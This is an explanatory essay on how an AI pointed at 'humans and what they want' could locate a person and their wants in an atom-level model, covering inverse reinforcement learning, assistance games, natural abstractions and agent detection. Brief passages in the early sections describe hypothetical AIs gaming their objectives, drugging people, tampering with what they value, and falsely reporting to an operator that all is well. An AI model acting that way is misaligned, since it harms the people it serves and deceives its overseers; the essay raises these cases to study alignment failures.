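# Pointing an AI at "humans and what they want": how a learner could tell a person from the atoms that make them up

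## What does it mean to point an AI at "humans and what they want"?

AI alignment is the field that studies how to build AI systems that pursue the aims their designers intend. A system that makes plans needs some criterion for ranking outcomes, and designers have two broad ways to supply one. They can specify it directly, as a list of values or a formula that scores outcomes. Or they can use a pointer, which is a description, an example or a causal link that picks out a target without spelling out its content. "Find the humans and do what they want" is a pointer, and so is coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought better and had matured together for longer. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Indirect normativity* uses its title as the general name for specifying an AI's values indirectly.

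A pointer's target is the thing in the world that its author meant, in this case a person and what that person wants. A pointer can be much shorter than a full description of its target, but the AI then has to work out what the pointer refers to. This takes more work when the AI models the world as atoms. It must determine which atoms form a person, why the pointer refers to the person rather than the cells or the household, and what the person's wants are about.

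### Why a pointer and not a list

The argument against lists is that a nearly correct one can still go badly wrong. In *The Value Learning Problem*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, Soares (2015) discusses a proposal that Bill Hibbard published in 2001. Hibbard suggested training a simple program to recognise happy faces, voices and postures, then building a far more capable machine to maximise the happiness that the program recognises. Soares objects that the machine would score best by mass-producing cheap animatronic dolls that set off the recogniser. If the designer required the emotions to come from real humans, the machine would drug people. If the designer also banned drugs, it would stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. Each patch rules out one method, but the machine still maximises the same count. Hibbard later acknowledged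 the flaw.

Soares takes the general explanation from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. When a goal covers only some features of the world, a system that searches hard for the top score will often push the other features to extremes, including some that people care about. Small systems show the same pattern. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. The worry depends on how hard the system searches. Soares grants in a footnote that a machine designed to optimise less fiercely may be a promising idea, but does not pursue it.

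Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, judge that writing out an operator's full intentions in machine-readable form is "implausible if not impossible", even for simple tasks. They borrow an alternative from computer vision, where nobody can write a rule that finds cats in photographs, but programmers can write a program that learns to find them from examples. Rohin Shah, in *What is ambitious value learning?*, similarly reasons that small errors in a hand-written goal can have bad results, while machine learning is good at using data to narrow a vast space of hypotheses, so perhaps well-chosen data could supply the goal.

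In MIRI's *Robust Delegation* (2018), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe a system that has correctly located value in human beings, but could make its job easier by giving people a drug that would make them care only about taking the drug. They therefore want a *stable* pointer, one that refers to what people value without giving the system a reason to tamper with it.

### The compressed pointer problem

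Demski (2021) observes in *The Pointers Problem* that designers cannot realistically load human values into a system in full. They might still load a small amount of information that "points at" those values, so that the system does its best to learn them in an appropriate way. Demski calls finding this information the compressed pointer problem. For example, an AI could have the abstract goal of cooperating with humans while knowing very little about them. Its goal would be aligned with theirs but not identical, and could be much simpler to state. In machine-learning terms, the designer needs a loss function (the formula that scores a learner's errors in training) that is right for learning human values.

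Demski asks, "How do you actually do the pointing?" Much research assumes that the designer trains a model of humans that represents each person's preferences as a utility function and their beliefs as a probability distribution, with a separate model of their irrationality. The AI then keeps the utility function and pairs it with better beliefs and planning. Demski doubts that values and beliefs separate so cleanly.

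This problem is often confused with related ones. Demski lists several: humans cannot fully evaluate their own values, many sets of values may fit the same evidence, the AI's model may lack the concepts that human values use, and the AI may find it easier to change people than to satisfy them. Demski sees Goodhart's law behind them all, and takes it to mean that an approximately right measure of value is almost never good enough once a system optimises it.

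A short pointer can pick out something as complex as a person only if the reader's model already contains the information the pointer leaves out. "The tenant of 14 Mill Lane" identifies someone in six words because the postman already knows about streets, house numbers and tenancies. Someone whose only map records soil chemistry couldn't use the phrase to find her.

A model's ontology is the set of basic things and properties it uses to describe the world. A postman and a soil chemist have different ontologies for the same town. Soares and Fallenstein call the matching task the ontology identification problem. Given goals stated in one ontology and a world model that may use another, the task is to find the goals' ontology within the world model. An example of the kind they use is a machine that must make diamond, which its programmers defined in terms of carbon atoms. The machine then adopts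 a physics in which atoms are not among the basic items.

Ontologies often differ in their level of description, the scale at which they describe a system, such as atoms, cells, persons or societies. The same object can be described at several levels, and an AI may change levels as it learns. Soares notes that a system might begin by modelling its operator as a simple rule that assigns scores and end by modelling the operator as cells made of atoms that arise from quantum fields. However the designer specified "the operator", the specification must still refer to the operator after that change.

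### How a machine infers what someone wants

A reward function assigns scores to outcomes or actions, and researchers use it as a model of what an agent wants. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to collect as much reward as it can under a given reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines inverse reinforcement learning as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. For example, a person who heads for the coffee machine every morning gives evidence of a reward function that scores coffee highly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who give this example, add that a robot watching this person should end up fetching coffee for them, not wanting it for itself.

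Real people make mistakes, so many versions assume that a person chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ). Q is the value of the action, including its later consequences, under the reward function that the learner is testing. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, the choice is random. In the limit of infinite β, the person always picks a best action, choosing evenly among ties.

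The learner then weighs its hypotheses by Bayes' rule. The new odds between two hypotheses equal the old odds times the ratio of the probabilities that each assigned to what happened. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the robot does not know whether the person wants a squat shape or a tall one. Two blocks already stand in a column. If the person wants the squat shape, the only good next move is to put a block beside the column, but if they want the tall shape, putting it on top is equally good.

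A person who never errs therefore places the block beside the column with probability 1 if she wants the squat shape and with probability 1/2 if she wants the tall one. Seeing her do so doubles the robot's odds on squat. If the robot started at 1 to 3, a 25% belief in squat, it moves to 2 to 3, or 40%. It still considers tall more likely, so it builds the tall shape even when she wants the squat one. Whenever the robot's starting belief in squat is below one third, she has no move that will prevent this mistake. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot assume the person knows it is watching. Someone who wanted the tall shape would then place the block on top, since that move leaves no doubt, so a block placed beside the column signals squat.

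The old odds can come from a simplicity prior, which gives hypotheses with shorter descriptions more initial probability. In the usual version, each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's weight, so a hypothesis ten bits longer than its rival starts at odds of 1 to 1,024. Ray Solomonoff used such a prior in the 1960s to define an idealised predictor that considers every computable environment. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this predictor is outside the world it predicts and connected to it only by an observation channel. The length of a description also depends on the language used, and a language for describing atoms has no short word for a person.

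### The stream labelled "human"

At no point in the block game does the robot ask who is playing. The formal definition makes that unnecessary. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their version cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and later writers call such set-ups assistance games. The game is a list of items:

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^{H}, \mathcal{A}^{R}\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

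S is the set of world states, T gives the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, Θ contains the possible settings of the reward function R, P₀ is the starting distribution, and γ discounts later rewards. Only the human observes the true setting θ. The important item here is A^H, the set of actions open to the human. The designer specifies this set in advance, and at every step the robot observes which action the human chose.

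In one example from that paper, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person can produce two staples, one staple and one paperclip, or two paperclips. The robot watches the choice and estimates how much the person prefers paperclips to staples. The game can't represent the person sneezing, leaning on the table or asking a colleague to take over.

Later work has kept the assumption. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's game, ten years on, has the same elements, with the human moving first. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, applied assistance games to building houses in the block-based video game Minecraft. Their assistant has to infer which house the person has in mind from more than 10^400 possibilities, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. With a simulated human and houses it had not seen in training, it cut the human's building actions from about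 200 to about 158 and built 27% of the target itself. That is a large advance in inferring goals under uncertainty. But every state of the game includes the players' locations, and the rules list the moves each player can make, so the assistant never has to work out which part of the world is the human.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the main method for training chat assistants, similarly treats anything submitted through the rating form as a human judgement.

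Even an idealised version of the problem assumes the human has already been identified. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asks the reader to suppose unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations, and then to find a reasonable account of what that human wants. Christiano considers this wide open, mainly because separating wants from mistakes requires a theory of human error. But to build the table, someone must already have decided which events in the world count as the human's observations and which as the human's actions.

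A contributor to the forum thread *ISO: Name of Problem* explains that the programmer usually makes that decision. A program that applies inverse reinforcement learning to recordings of driving never has to reason about the difference between the car and the driver, because the programmer has already chosen the format of the data, the reward function and the actions. These choices largely determine the level at which the program looks for a goal. The driver's choices happen to cause the interesting variation in the recordings, so if the method succeeds, the result describes what the driver wants on the road. The contributor thinks this works only for narrow value learning, which infers what someone wants within a limited task, and not for ambitious value learning, which Shah defines as seeking an explicit utility function for an AI to maximise.

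The label can also fail in ordinary use. John Wentworth (2019), in *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*, imagines an AI that learns what its operator wants from keyboard input. Sometimes a cat walks across the keys. The programmers add a filter, which removes the cat's typing along with some confusing but important messages from the operator. Wentworth concludes that nothing in the world is exactly the human's output channel, so it does not help for the AI to be uncertain about where the channel is. One commenter thought this went too far, arguing that a designer could create such a channel but could not make it safe from tampering.

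Shah, replying under Wentworth's post, expected common sense to deal with most of this, because useful AI systems will need it and a system that has it can tell a cat's typing from a person's. In Shah's view, the remaining work was to make sure that the system applies its common sense to its instructions and that it is not trying to deceive anyone. Wentworth answered that if the system's objective refers to the keyboard, knowing about cats gives the system no reason to discount what the cat typed. Assistants trained since then do interpret everyday instructions sensibly, much as Shah predicted. But Wentworth's objection concerns which of the many things a system understands its objective refers to, and good understanding alone does not settle that.

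MIRI's researchers had identified the missing step some years earlier. In Soares's sketch of a machine that acts as its operators intend, the designer must "specially demarcate" some part of the AI's world model as the model of the operator before rules for extracting preferences can be applied. Soares and Fallenstein ask for a method that would still work once the model becomes arbitrarily accurate and represents the operator as one subsystem of a larger world. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Robust Delegation*, ask how a learner could robustly identify "humans" at all, and warn that merely decent object recognition could lead the system back to gaming its goal.

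### Mara reaches for a glass of water

Mara is standing in her kitchen, reaching for a glass of water. An AI is observing the scene, and its designers have given it the pointer "find the human and do what she wants". Its model contains only the positions and motions of about 10^28 atoms, with no label marking which ones belong to a human. Roughly 7 × 10^27 of them are in Mara's body. The rest make up the glass, the water, the air and her partner, who is sitting at the table.

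No working AI models a kitchen atom by atom, but this extreme case is useful because it removes every label a designer might have included without noticing. Suppose the model is good enough to compute where each atom will be a second from now. The AI can then predict that one cluster of atoms will close around another without any entry for "hand", "glass" or "thirst". Wentworth lists this as a basic difficulty with agents that are part of the physical world, because their parts can be predicted without considering choices or beliefs. In an assistance game, the designer would have entered "reaches for glass" as the human's action, and the robot would have updated its odds on what the human wants. The atom-level model has no variable for the human's action.

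At least six things in the kitchen are candidates for what the pointer picks out.

| Candidate target | Why it might qualify | What "do what she wants" could turn into |
|---|---|---|
| The atoms now in Mara's body | The most literal reading of "that body there" | Looking after those particular atoms, including the ones she breathes out |
| Her cells | Each takes in nutrients and keeps itself in repair | Keeping the cells supplied, whatever becomes of her plans |
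| Her arm | It does the moving | Getting the hand to the glass, even if she has changed her mind |
| Mara | The designers meant her | Helping her to a drink, if a drink is what she is after |
| Mara plus the glass | Once she grips it, the two move together | Keeping the glass in her hand |
| Her household | It shares a kitchen, a budget and a shopping list | Leaving the last clean glass for her partner |

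The designers meant only Mara, and any human observer would pick her without noticing that there was a choice. The AI's model contains all six candidates, in that it contains all their atoms, but it marks no candidate as special.

To get from the atoms to Mara and her wants, the AI has to answer four questions. One is where Mara ends and her surroundings begin. Her skin seems like the natural boundary, but air is entering her body through her lungs, water is about to enter it too, and the atoms inside will not be the same ones next year. If the AI tracks a fixed set of atoms, it will gradually lose track of her, and if it groups whatever moves together, it will count the glass as part of her.

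But a boundary is not enough, because the glass has one too. The AI must also decide whether the thing inside a boundary is an agent, meaning that goals and beliefs explain its behaviour well. Mara's hand moves toward the glass, and water from an open tap moves toward the drain. A physicist can describe both as matter following forces, but only Mara is trying to get something.

Several nested things may pass both tests at once. A white blood cell chases bacteria, Mara goes for the water, and her household saves for a holiday. Each has an edge of some kind and behaves, to some degree, as if it wanted something. The AI then needs a reason to pick Mara, and the phrase "the human" provides one only if the AI already knows at what scale to look for humans.

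An AI that had found Mara would still have to work out what her wants are about. She might want the water, the end of her thirst, or something for the basil on the windowsill. If the glass held clear vinegar, she would reach for it in the same way, and she would still want water. Her want is framed in terms of her own picture of the kitchen, which contains water and glasses, while the AI's picture contains atoms. Wentworth called this kind of mismatch the pointers problem. Her wants also extend beyond what she will see. Soares describes an operator whose friend must go into hiding. The AI can take the friend to safety, or abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well and spend the savings to make the operator's life more pleasant. Judging only by her own experience, an operator who trusts the report may prefer the second option, but most people who knew the facts would be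 horrified by it.

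## Can the boundary of one person be found in a model made of atoms?

An AI that is to do what Mara wants must first keep track of Mara. *Pointing to a Flower* (Wentworth, 2020) poses that part of the task separately, with a plant in place of a person. A user outlines one flower in the opening frame of a garden simulation that tracks every molecule. At any later moment, the code must be able to find that flower, draw a box around it, render it without its background and list the particles it then contains, even though the flower moves, blooms, wilts, replaces most of its molecules and may have lookalikes nearby. The code may return an error once the flower has died and rotted away.

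The outline makes this case easier than the kitchen, which has none. But the same problem arises in the kitchen, where a learner that knows which atoms make up Mara at noon must work out which ones make her up at five past.

### Simple rules and where they fail

Wentworth lists the obvious rules along with a counterexample to each. They fail for Mara in much the same ways.

| The target is ... | How the rule loses the flower | How it loses Mara |
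|---|---|---|
| the same molecules | Most of them turn over | She breathes, drinks and sheds skin |
| the same region of space | The flower moves | She walks to the table |
| whatever looks the same in a picture | It blooms or wilts, and its neighbours look like it | She puts on a coat, or her twin comes in |
| one instance of a recurring pattern | There may be no other flowers | She may be the only person in the model |
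| dense matter connected to the starting region | Someone dunks it in a bucket of water | She gets into the bath |
| cells with the same DNA, and anything within a few microns of them | A microscopy technique that swells the specimen bursts its cells, yet it is still the same flower | Her identical twin has the same DNA |

The first rule soon fails because the body keeps replacing its cells. Sender and Milo's *The distribution of cellular turnover in the human body* (2021) estimates that the body replaces 80 grams of cells a day, give or take 20. UVA School of Medicine's 2021 summary, which has the same title, puts this at 330 billion of the body's roughly 30 trillion cells, or nearly four million a second. At that rate, the body makes as many new cells as it contains about every 80 days, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Cell Replacement by the Numbers*. That is an average, and blood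 and the lining of the gut account for most of the turnover. Some heart and brain cells may last a lifetime, though the material inside them changes too.

The DNA rule looks more promising because her genome stays with her, though most of her cells don't contain it. *Incomplete Healing as a Cause of Aging* gives typical counts of 5 trillion cells with a nucleus and 25 trillion red blood cells without one, along with 38 trillion bacteria with their own DNA. The margin of a few microns would include a red blood cell squeezing through a capillary, because the capillary wall has nuclei, but would usually miss one in the middle of the aorta.

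### Drawing the boundary where the least information gets out

Wentworth's own proposal is to choose the boundary using a general account of abstraction. Most of the detail in any part of the world has no effect that anyone could detect from far away, and a good high-level description keeps only the detail that has such an effect.

We first pick a candidate boundary. It extends through time as well as space, so Mara's is a kind of tube whose cross-section at noon is the outline the user drew. We call the variables inside the boundary X, the variables far from it Y, and the noisy variables in between Z, such as those describing the jostling air molecules around her.

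Next, find the smallest summary of X that carries everything X reveals about Y. In symbols, f(X) is a summary for which

$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X)).$$

Mara's outline belongs in f(X) because light carries it across the room. Her voice and warmth belong there too. The arrangement of cells in her liver mostly doesn't, because the noise in Z wipes out whatever traces of it leave her body.

The last step is to compare f(X) for this boundary with f(X) for slightly different boundaries that share the same starting outline. The proposal is that the object lies inside a boundary where the summary is locally minimal, meaning that every small change to the boundary makes the summary larger.

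This should pick out Mara because a boundary that follows her needs a much shorter summary than one that stays by the sink when she walks away. If the boundary stays, her liver is inside it at noon but at the table by five past, and the table now counts as far away. The liver's structure barely changes in five minutes, so its arrangement at noon carries a great deal of information about the liver now in Y, and all of that information has to go into f(X). The same holds for her fillings and the branching of her arteries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 bits describe everything about her that reaches the rest of the house and a million bits describe the inner detail that lasts through the day. The summary would then need about 50 bits for a boundary that follows her and about a million for one that stays behind.

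This handles most of the cases in the table. The arrangement of Mara's body outlasts the molecules in it, so replacing them isn't a problem. Bathwater scrambles fine detail at least as well as air does, so the approach also works when she is in the bath. A twin has the same genome but different arteries, which distinguish the two. The AI doesn't need to know what the arrangement is, only to have a model in which Mara has some inner structure that mostly persists. Wentworth similarly assumes that the veins of a flower outside the window run the same way today as yesterday, though he has never looked at them.

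Wentworth described the idea as formalisable but not yet formalised, and had no simulation in which to try it.

### What if the model leaves nothing to chance?

The argument depends on the AI's uncertainty. If an AI already knows where every atom is and will be, Mara's state at noon gives it no new information about her state at 12:05, and it needs no summary at any boundary. The atom-level model of the kitchen comes close to providing this knowledge. Wentworth first answered that real observers are uncertain about low-level detail, but found this unsatisfying because a mind with perfect knowledge of a flower's molecules should still be able to use the concept of a flower.

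The second answer uses causation instead of information, requiring f(X) to include whatever is needed to predict Y after an intervention on X. If the boundary stays by the sink when Mara moves to the table, she counts as "far away", and moving one of her fillings changes the far-away variables. If the boundary follows her, moving the filling changes almost nothing in the next room. Wentworth expects chaos to make the remaining small effects look like noise, and admits this part is hand-wavy. In a strictly deterministic world, moving one molecule would eventually change the exact position of every other molecule in the house, so the answer seems to need some limit on how precisely the far-away variables are described.

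Another worry is that microwaves passing through a flower carry traces of its insides, which a clever physicist could read from three metres away. Wentworth replies that the "boundary" only sorts the model's variables into groups, so the microwaves can count as nearby. They matter only if they carry the detail into some other object before noise destroys it. A hospital X-ray of Mara does carry such detail onto film, but the film records the same bones whichever way the boundary goes after noon. It should therefore add about the same amount to every summary and not move the minimum.

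The score could also favor the wrong boundary, one that weaves around individual particles and follows each one that touches Mara so that even less information escapes. Wentworth would add the boundary's complexity to the score. As with any simplicity prior, the result then depends on the language used to describe the boundary. That dependence is probably harmless here, because in any language one would be likely to use, a tube that tracks a vast number of separate particles takes far longer to describe than one shaped roughly like a walking person.

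### Petals, half-flowers and other minima

One commenter asked how the code could determine that the user was not pointing at a petal or at "this cubic meter of air", which people can also refer to. According to Wentworth, the boundary of a petal is probably another local minimum, so only the starting outline indicates that the user meant the whole flower. A cubic metre of air has no such boundary, and neither does the north half of a flower. Five minutes later, the cubic metre of air could be the same region, the same molecules or the region displaced by the wind, and there is no reason to choose one of these over the others.

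The set of candidates is therefore much smaller than the set of all possible shapes, and a rough outline may be enough, because the code can move it to the nearest minimum. But the set still includes objects nobody would normally think of, such as another commenter's example of the flower minus one particular cell. Wentworth accepted that as a well-defined object because a person asked to keep track of it could do so. By the same standard, Mara's arm and her cells are also well-defined objects. For now, which of these objects the code finds depends only on the user's outline.

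The method also finds only things with a persistent low-level structure. In the same discussion, a commenter pointed out that "emotion", "grammar" and "running" are recurring patterns with no such structure behind them, and Wentworth agreed. The "what they want" half of "humans and what they want" may be a pattern of this kind too.

### Natural latents

Five years later, in *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) published theorems about the summary itself. They consider two modellers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each modeller explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, a quantity the modeller infers but never observes directly. Their latents may be entirely different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value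 of his could work out the value of hers.

The answer has two conditions. Write Λ for Alice's latent.

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone. In terms of entropy, the average number of bits still missing, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Two scans of Mara's wrist, made a year apart, give an example small enough to check by hand. Each scan records two yes-or-no facts. The first is whether the wrist has an old fracture, which has a 50% chance beforehand and is the same on both scans. The second is whether the number of water molecules in the wrist is odd, which is effectively an independent coin toss on each scan.

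| Candidate latent | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | Fails: the scans still share 1 bit | Holds trivially |
| The fracture | Holds | Holds |
| Everything on the first scan | Holds | Fails: the second scan leaves 1 bit missing |

Only the fracture passes both tests. Now suppose Bob uses any latent that mediates between the two scans. Everything the scans have in common must then come through his latent, and since the fracture shows up in full on both, his latent must determine it. The converse also holds. Bob could use the whole first scan or the whole second scan as his latent, since each of them mediates. To guarantee that Bob's latent determines Alice's in both cases, hers must be computable from either scan alone, which is the redundancy condition. Natural latents are therefore the only ones with this guarantee.

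The theorems still hold approximately when their conditions are only approximately met. In the paper's example, a modeller named Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails was in the majority in each. Every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, because the flips are independent once it is known. The majority result is nearly redundant, because both batches almost always give the same one. They tend to disagree only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, and on average the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most twice that uncertainty about the majority, or about 0.12 bits.

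The example closest to Mara is a system that changes step by step at random. If one part of its state is almost certainly unchanged after some number of steps and the rest has been thoroughly scrambled, the unchanged part is approximately a natural latent between the earlier and later states. Mara's fracture and the layout of her arteries both serve as that unchanged part between this year and next.

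This is encouraging for an AI that models the world as atoms. If its latents account for everything that Mara at breakfast and Mara at supper have in common, then any natural latent a person uses for the same purpose is some function of them. But the theorem doesn't specify that function, and Wentworth and Lorell note that two agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. Natural latents don't exist for every pair of observables. The set-up also requires Alice and Bob to agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. Using "Mara at breakfast" and "Mara at supper" as the two parts assumes that someone has already identified her at both times, which was the flower problem.

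The theory also depends more than it appears to on the assumption that two modellers make identical predictions. An earlier post on the theory, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, describes a channel that takes in a million random bits and puts out a million. One modeller is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, so roughly 50 bits of evidence would persuade either of them. The first modeller's natural latent contains all million bits and the second's is empty, so modellers whose predictions are about 50 bits apart can have concepts that differ by a million bits.

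Constructing the latents differently partly fixes the problem, as the two modellers then disagree by only about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies about the channel. Some commenters doubted that there was a problem, since a short experimental result can rightly overturn how a scientist divides up a subject. That seems right for scientists, but it's less reassuring if the concept that changes is the one an AI uses to locate the person it is working for.

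### Does the summary depend on who is looking?

The Topos Institute slides *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* divide Wentworth's wider conjecture, the natural abstraction hypothesis, into two parts: most human concepts summarise what is relevant far away, and a wide range of cognitive architectures converge on approximately the same concepts. If it holds, an AI that learned about the world without labels would still end up with a concept close to "Mara". Experiments are needed to test how far this is true of trained models. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, set out proofs for several of the theoretical results but criticised the research programme's progress and its relevance to alignment.

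Martín Soto challenged Wentworth on the word "natural" in an exchange published as *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*. Soto argued that pressure is a useful summary of a gas for creatures like us, but that someone who cared only about the position of one particle would learn nothing from it. Wentworth answered that people cannot choose what to track, because their instruments limit what they can distinguish. With measurements of ordinary precision, he argued, chaos makes the particle's later position unpredictable beyond what pressure, volume and temperature already imply, so those three remain the right summary even for someone who cares about the particle. Soto replied that an observer with different senses could then have different summaries, and Wentworth agreed.

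Soto and Wentworth also discussed whether this dependence on observers matters in practice. Soto imagined an AI that had come to care about some molecular pattern and had reshaped its concepts around it. Wentworth replied that a capable agent often doesn't know in advance what it will need, like someone playing a board game whose winning condition is revealed only near the end, so it benefits from learning many abstractions and being able to pick up new ones. Soto gave the example of people, who cannot see infrared but can build a thermal camera. Soto still held that the dependence is real, but guessed that it would not obstruct Wentworth's plans. A later post, *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues against the natural abstraction hypothesis on similar grounds.

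In the kitchen example, the concession matters most for a model that tracks every atom exactly, because Wentworth's answer about the gas relied on limited precision. An AI that learns from cameras and human writing is in a much better position, because it sees roughly what people see.

### Finding objects without an outline

The flower proposal and the theorems both require someone to mark out the thing in question first. Martin Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, looked for a definition that avoids this requirement, in artificial worlds that run on one simple rule. He often uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours. Five live cells can form a glider, a shape that reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. The glider soon occupies none of the cells it started in, but anyone watching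 would still call it the same glider.

Biehl argues that a definition of an individual must not rule out anything that known agents do. Agents have many parts and can exchange them. They can also exist in one possible history of the world and be missing from another, or appear somewhere else. An individual therefore can't be defined as a fixed set of grid cells, because those cells exist in every history, with or without the glider. The flower proposal also has a gap here, because its boundary is a fixed set of variables. Mara might go to the table or to the door, and no single tube matches her path in both cases.

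Biehl therefore starts from patterns, meaning particular values at particular places and times. The guiding idea is that every part of an individual makes every other part more probable. An arm without a body is rare, and an arm with a body is common. For a pattern x, take every way π of cutting it into two or more parts b, and compute

$$\iota(x) = \min_{\pi} \, \log \frac{p(x)}{\prod_{b \in \pi} p(x_b)}.$$

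The pattern counts as an individual if ι(x) is above zero. This means that, however the pattern is divided into parts, the whole is more probable than those parts would be if they occurred together by coincidence.

A made-up example shows why the formula takes the minimum. Suppose Mara's left half and right half each occur in 1 of 1,000 possible histories, and both occur together in 1 of 1,250. If the halves were independent, they would occur together in only 1 of a million, so the whole is 800 times more probable than chance predicts. Now add a teapot next door, which is present in 1 of 10 histories whether or not Mara is. Mara and the teapot occur together in 1 of 12,500, exactly as chance predicts. The logarithm for the cut between them is therefore zero, so Mara plus teapot is not an individual, even though Mara's own halves are strongly correlated.

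The glass in Mara's hand is harder to exclude. A glass held in mid-air makes a hand around it much more probable, and a curled hand makes a glass somewhat more probable. Mara and the glass together would therefore likely count as an individual for as long as she grips it. Biehl leaves open whether individuals may overlap. The calculation also grows very quickly with the size of the pattern. A pattern of only ten cells can be divided in 115,974 ways, and the thesis works out its individuals only for systems of two variables.

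*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm that runs on larger systems. It looks for a Markov blanket, a set of boundary variables whose values, once known, make the inside and the outside independent. That condition alone is far too weak, since every microscopic element has a blanket at every moment. Beck and Ramstead add a preference for the division that gives the simplest account of how the whole system moves. The algorithm labels each element as inside, boundary or outside. The labels can change as matter passes through, but no element can go directly from inside to outside.

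Wentworth had suggested testing the flower idea on a wave, which moves and changes its material but takes little computation to simulate. One of Beck and Ramstead's tests is similar, although it uses their own criterion. They simulated 200 flames travelling along fuses and recorded temperature, fuel and oxidiser at 200 points. In the most common result, the algorithm labelled the burning zone as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary, and it stopped labelling an object when the flame went out. In some runs it labelled the burned stretch as the object instead, but those solutions scored lower.

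For Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which swinging balls pass on their momentum, the most common result identified the object as whichever balls were moving, on either side. That makes sense in physics but is strange if the goal is to track a particular ball.

The last test was a simulated cell that formed from a random mix of particles. Beck and Ramstead allowed for 11 objects and the algorithm found five: the early disorder, a simple membrane, a more complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight one. It separated membrane from nucleus without being given an outline. But it gave the membrane a new label once the membrane had developed, and the flower code was supposed to follow its target through that sort of change.

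Given a starting outline of Mara, there is a plausible account of how a boundary could stay on her as she crosses the kitchen. In small simulations, a related method can do part of this without a starting outline. The result is a persisting object. Biehl notes that soap bubbles also meet the condition for being one, since half a bubble lasts only a split second. Under Biehl's working definition, an agent must also perceive, act and pursue goals. The thesis proposes formal definitions of perception and action, but not of goals.

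## What evidence separates a thing with goals from a mechanism?

Mara and her glass are both persisting objects and obey the same physics. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argued that something like Mara differs from a glass in the method of prediction that works on her. He described three such methods, which he called stances.

An observer who takes the physical stance works out what a thing is made of and what is acting on it, then uses the laws of physics to predict what it will do. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, the observer ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will do what its designer built it to do. Most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but they would need physics to predict what it would do if someone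 filled it with liquid helium. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, decides what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

Dennett holds that anything whose behavior this last method predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs. He applies the method to chess computers, clams and thermostats, and mentions an electrician who protected a water pump by reasoning that lightning always wants the best path to the ground but can be tricked into taking the second-best. If the method works even on lightning, a few correct predictions can't be enough to distinguish Mara from the water in the sink. Describing something in terms of goals has to predict its behavior better, or with less effort, than the alternatives.

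Someone who knows the rules of chess and assumes that a chess computer wants to win can often guess its next move. In his 1971 essay *Intentional Systems*, Dennett called predicting the computer's play from its physics "pointless and herculean", because the machine has far too many relevant physical variables.

### Weighing devices against agents

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a calculation. It describes a device as a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent by the function it is trying to maximise. Three of Dennett's examples show how the two descriptions compare. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, which "it wants to reach the ground" does not. For a thermostat, the device description ("if it's too cold, start heating") and the agent description ("keep the room near the set temperature") are about equally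 simple. For a game-playing program, the agent description can be the better one even if the program only reacts. For example, the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, chooses good moves without searching ahead, but its mechanical description is a very long list of numbers, while its goal is simply to win at Go.

The calculation starts from a record of the system's inputs x and outputs y. One hypothesis is that some device produced the outputs. Since nobody knows which device, Orseau and colleagues take a weighted average, or mixture, over all the devices they consider:

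$$M_d = \sum_d w_d \, P(y \mid x, d).$$

The other hypothesis is that an agent produced them. For each possible goal u, the observer works out the best actions in every situation. The agent takes one of these with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Averaging over every ε from 0 to 1 avoids having to decide in advance how competent the agent is. A second mixture then combines the goals:

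$$M_g = \sum_u w_u \, P(y \mid x, u).$$

With equal prior odds on the two mixtures, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}.$$

Averaging penalises flexibility because a mixture that could fit almost any behaviour gives little probability to each one, so it gains less when one of its members happens to fit.

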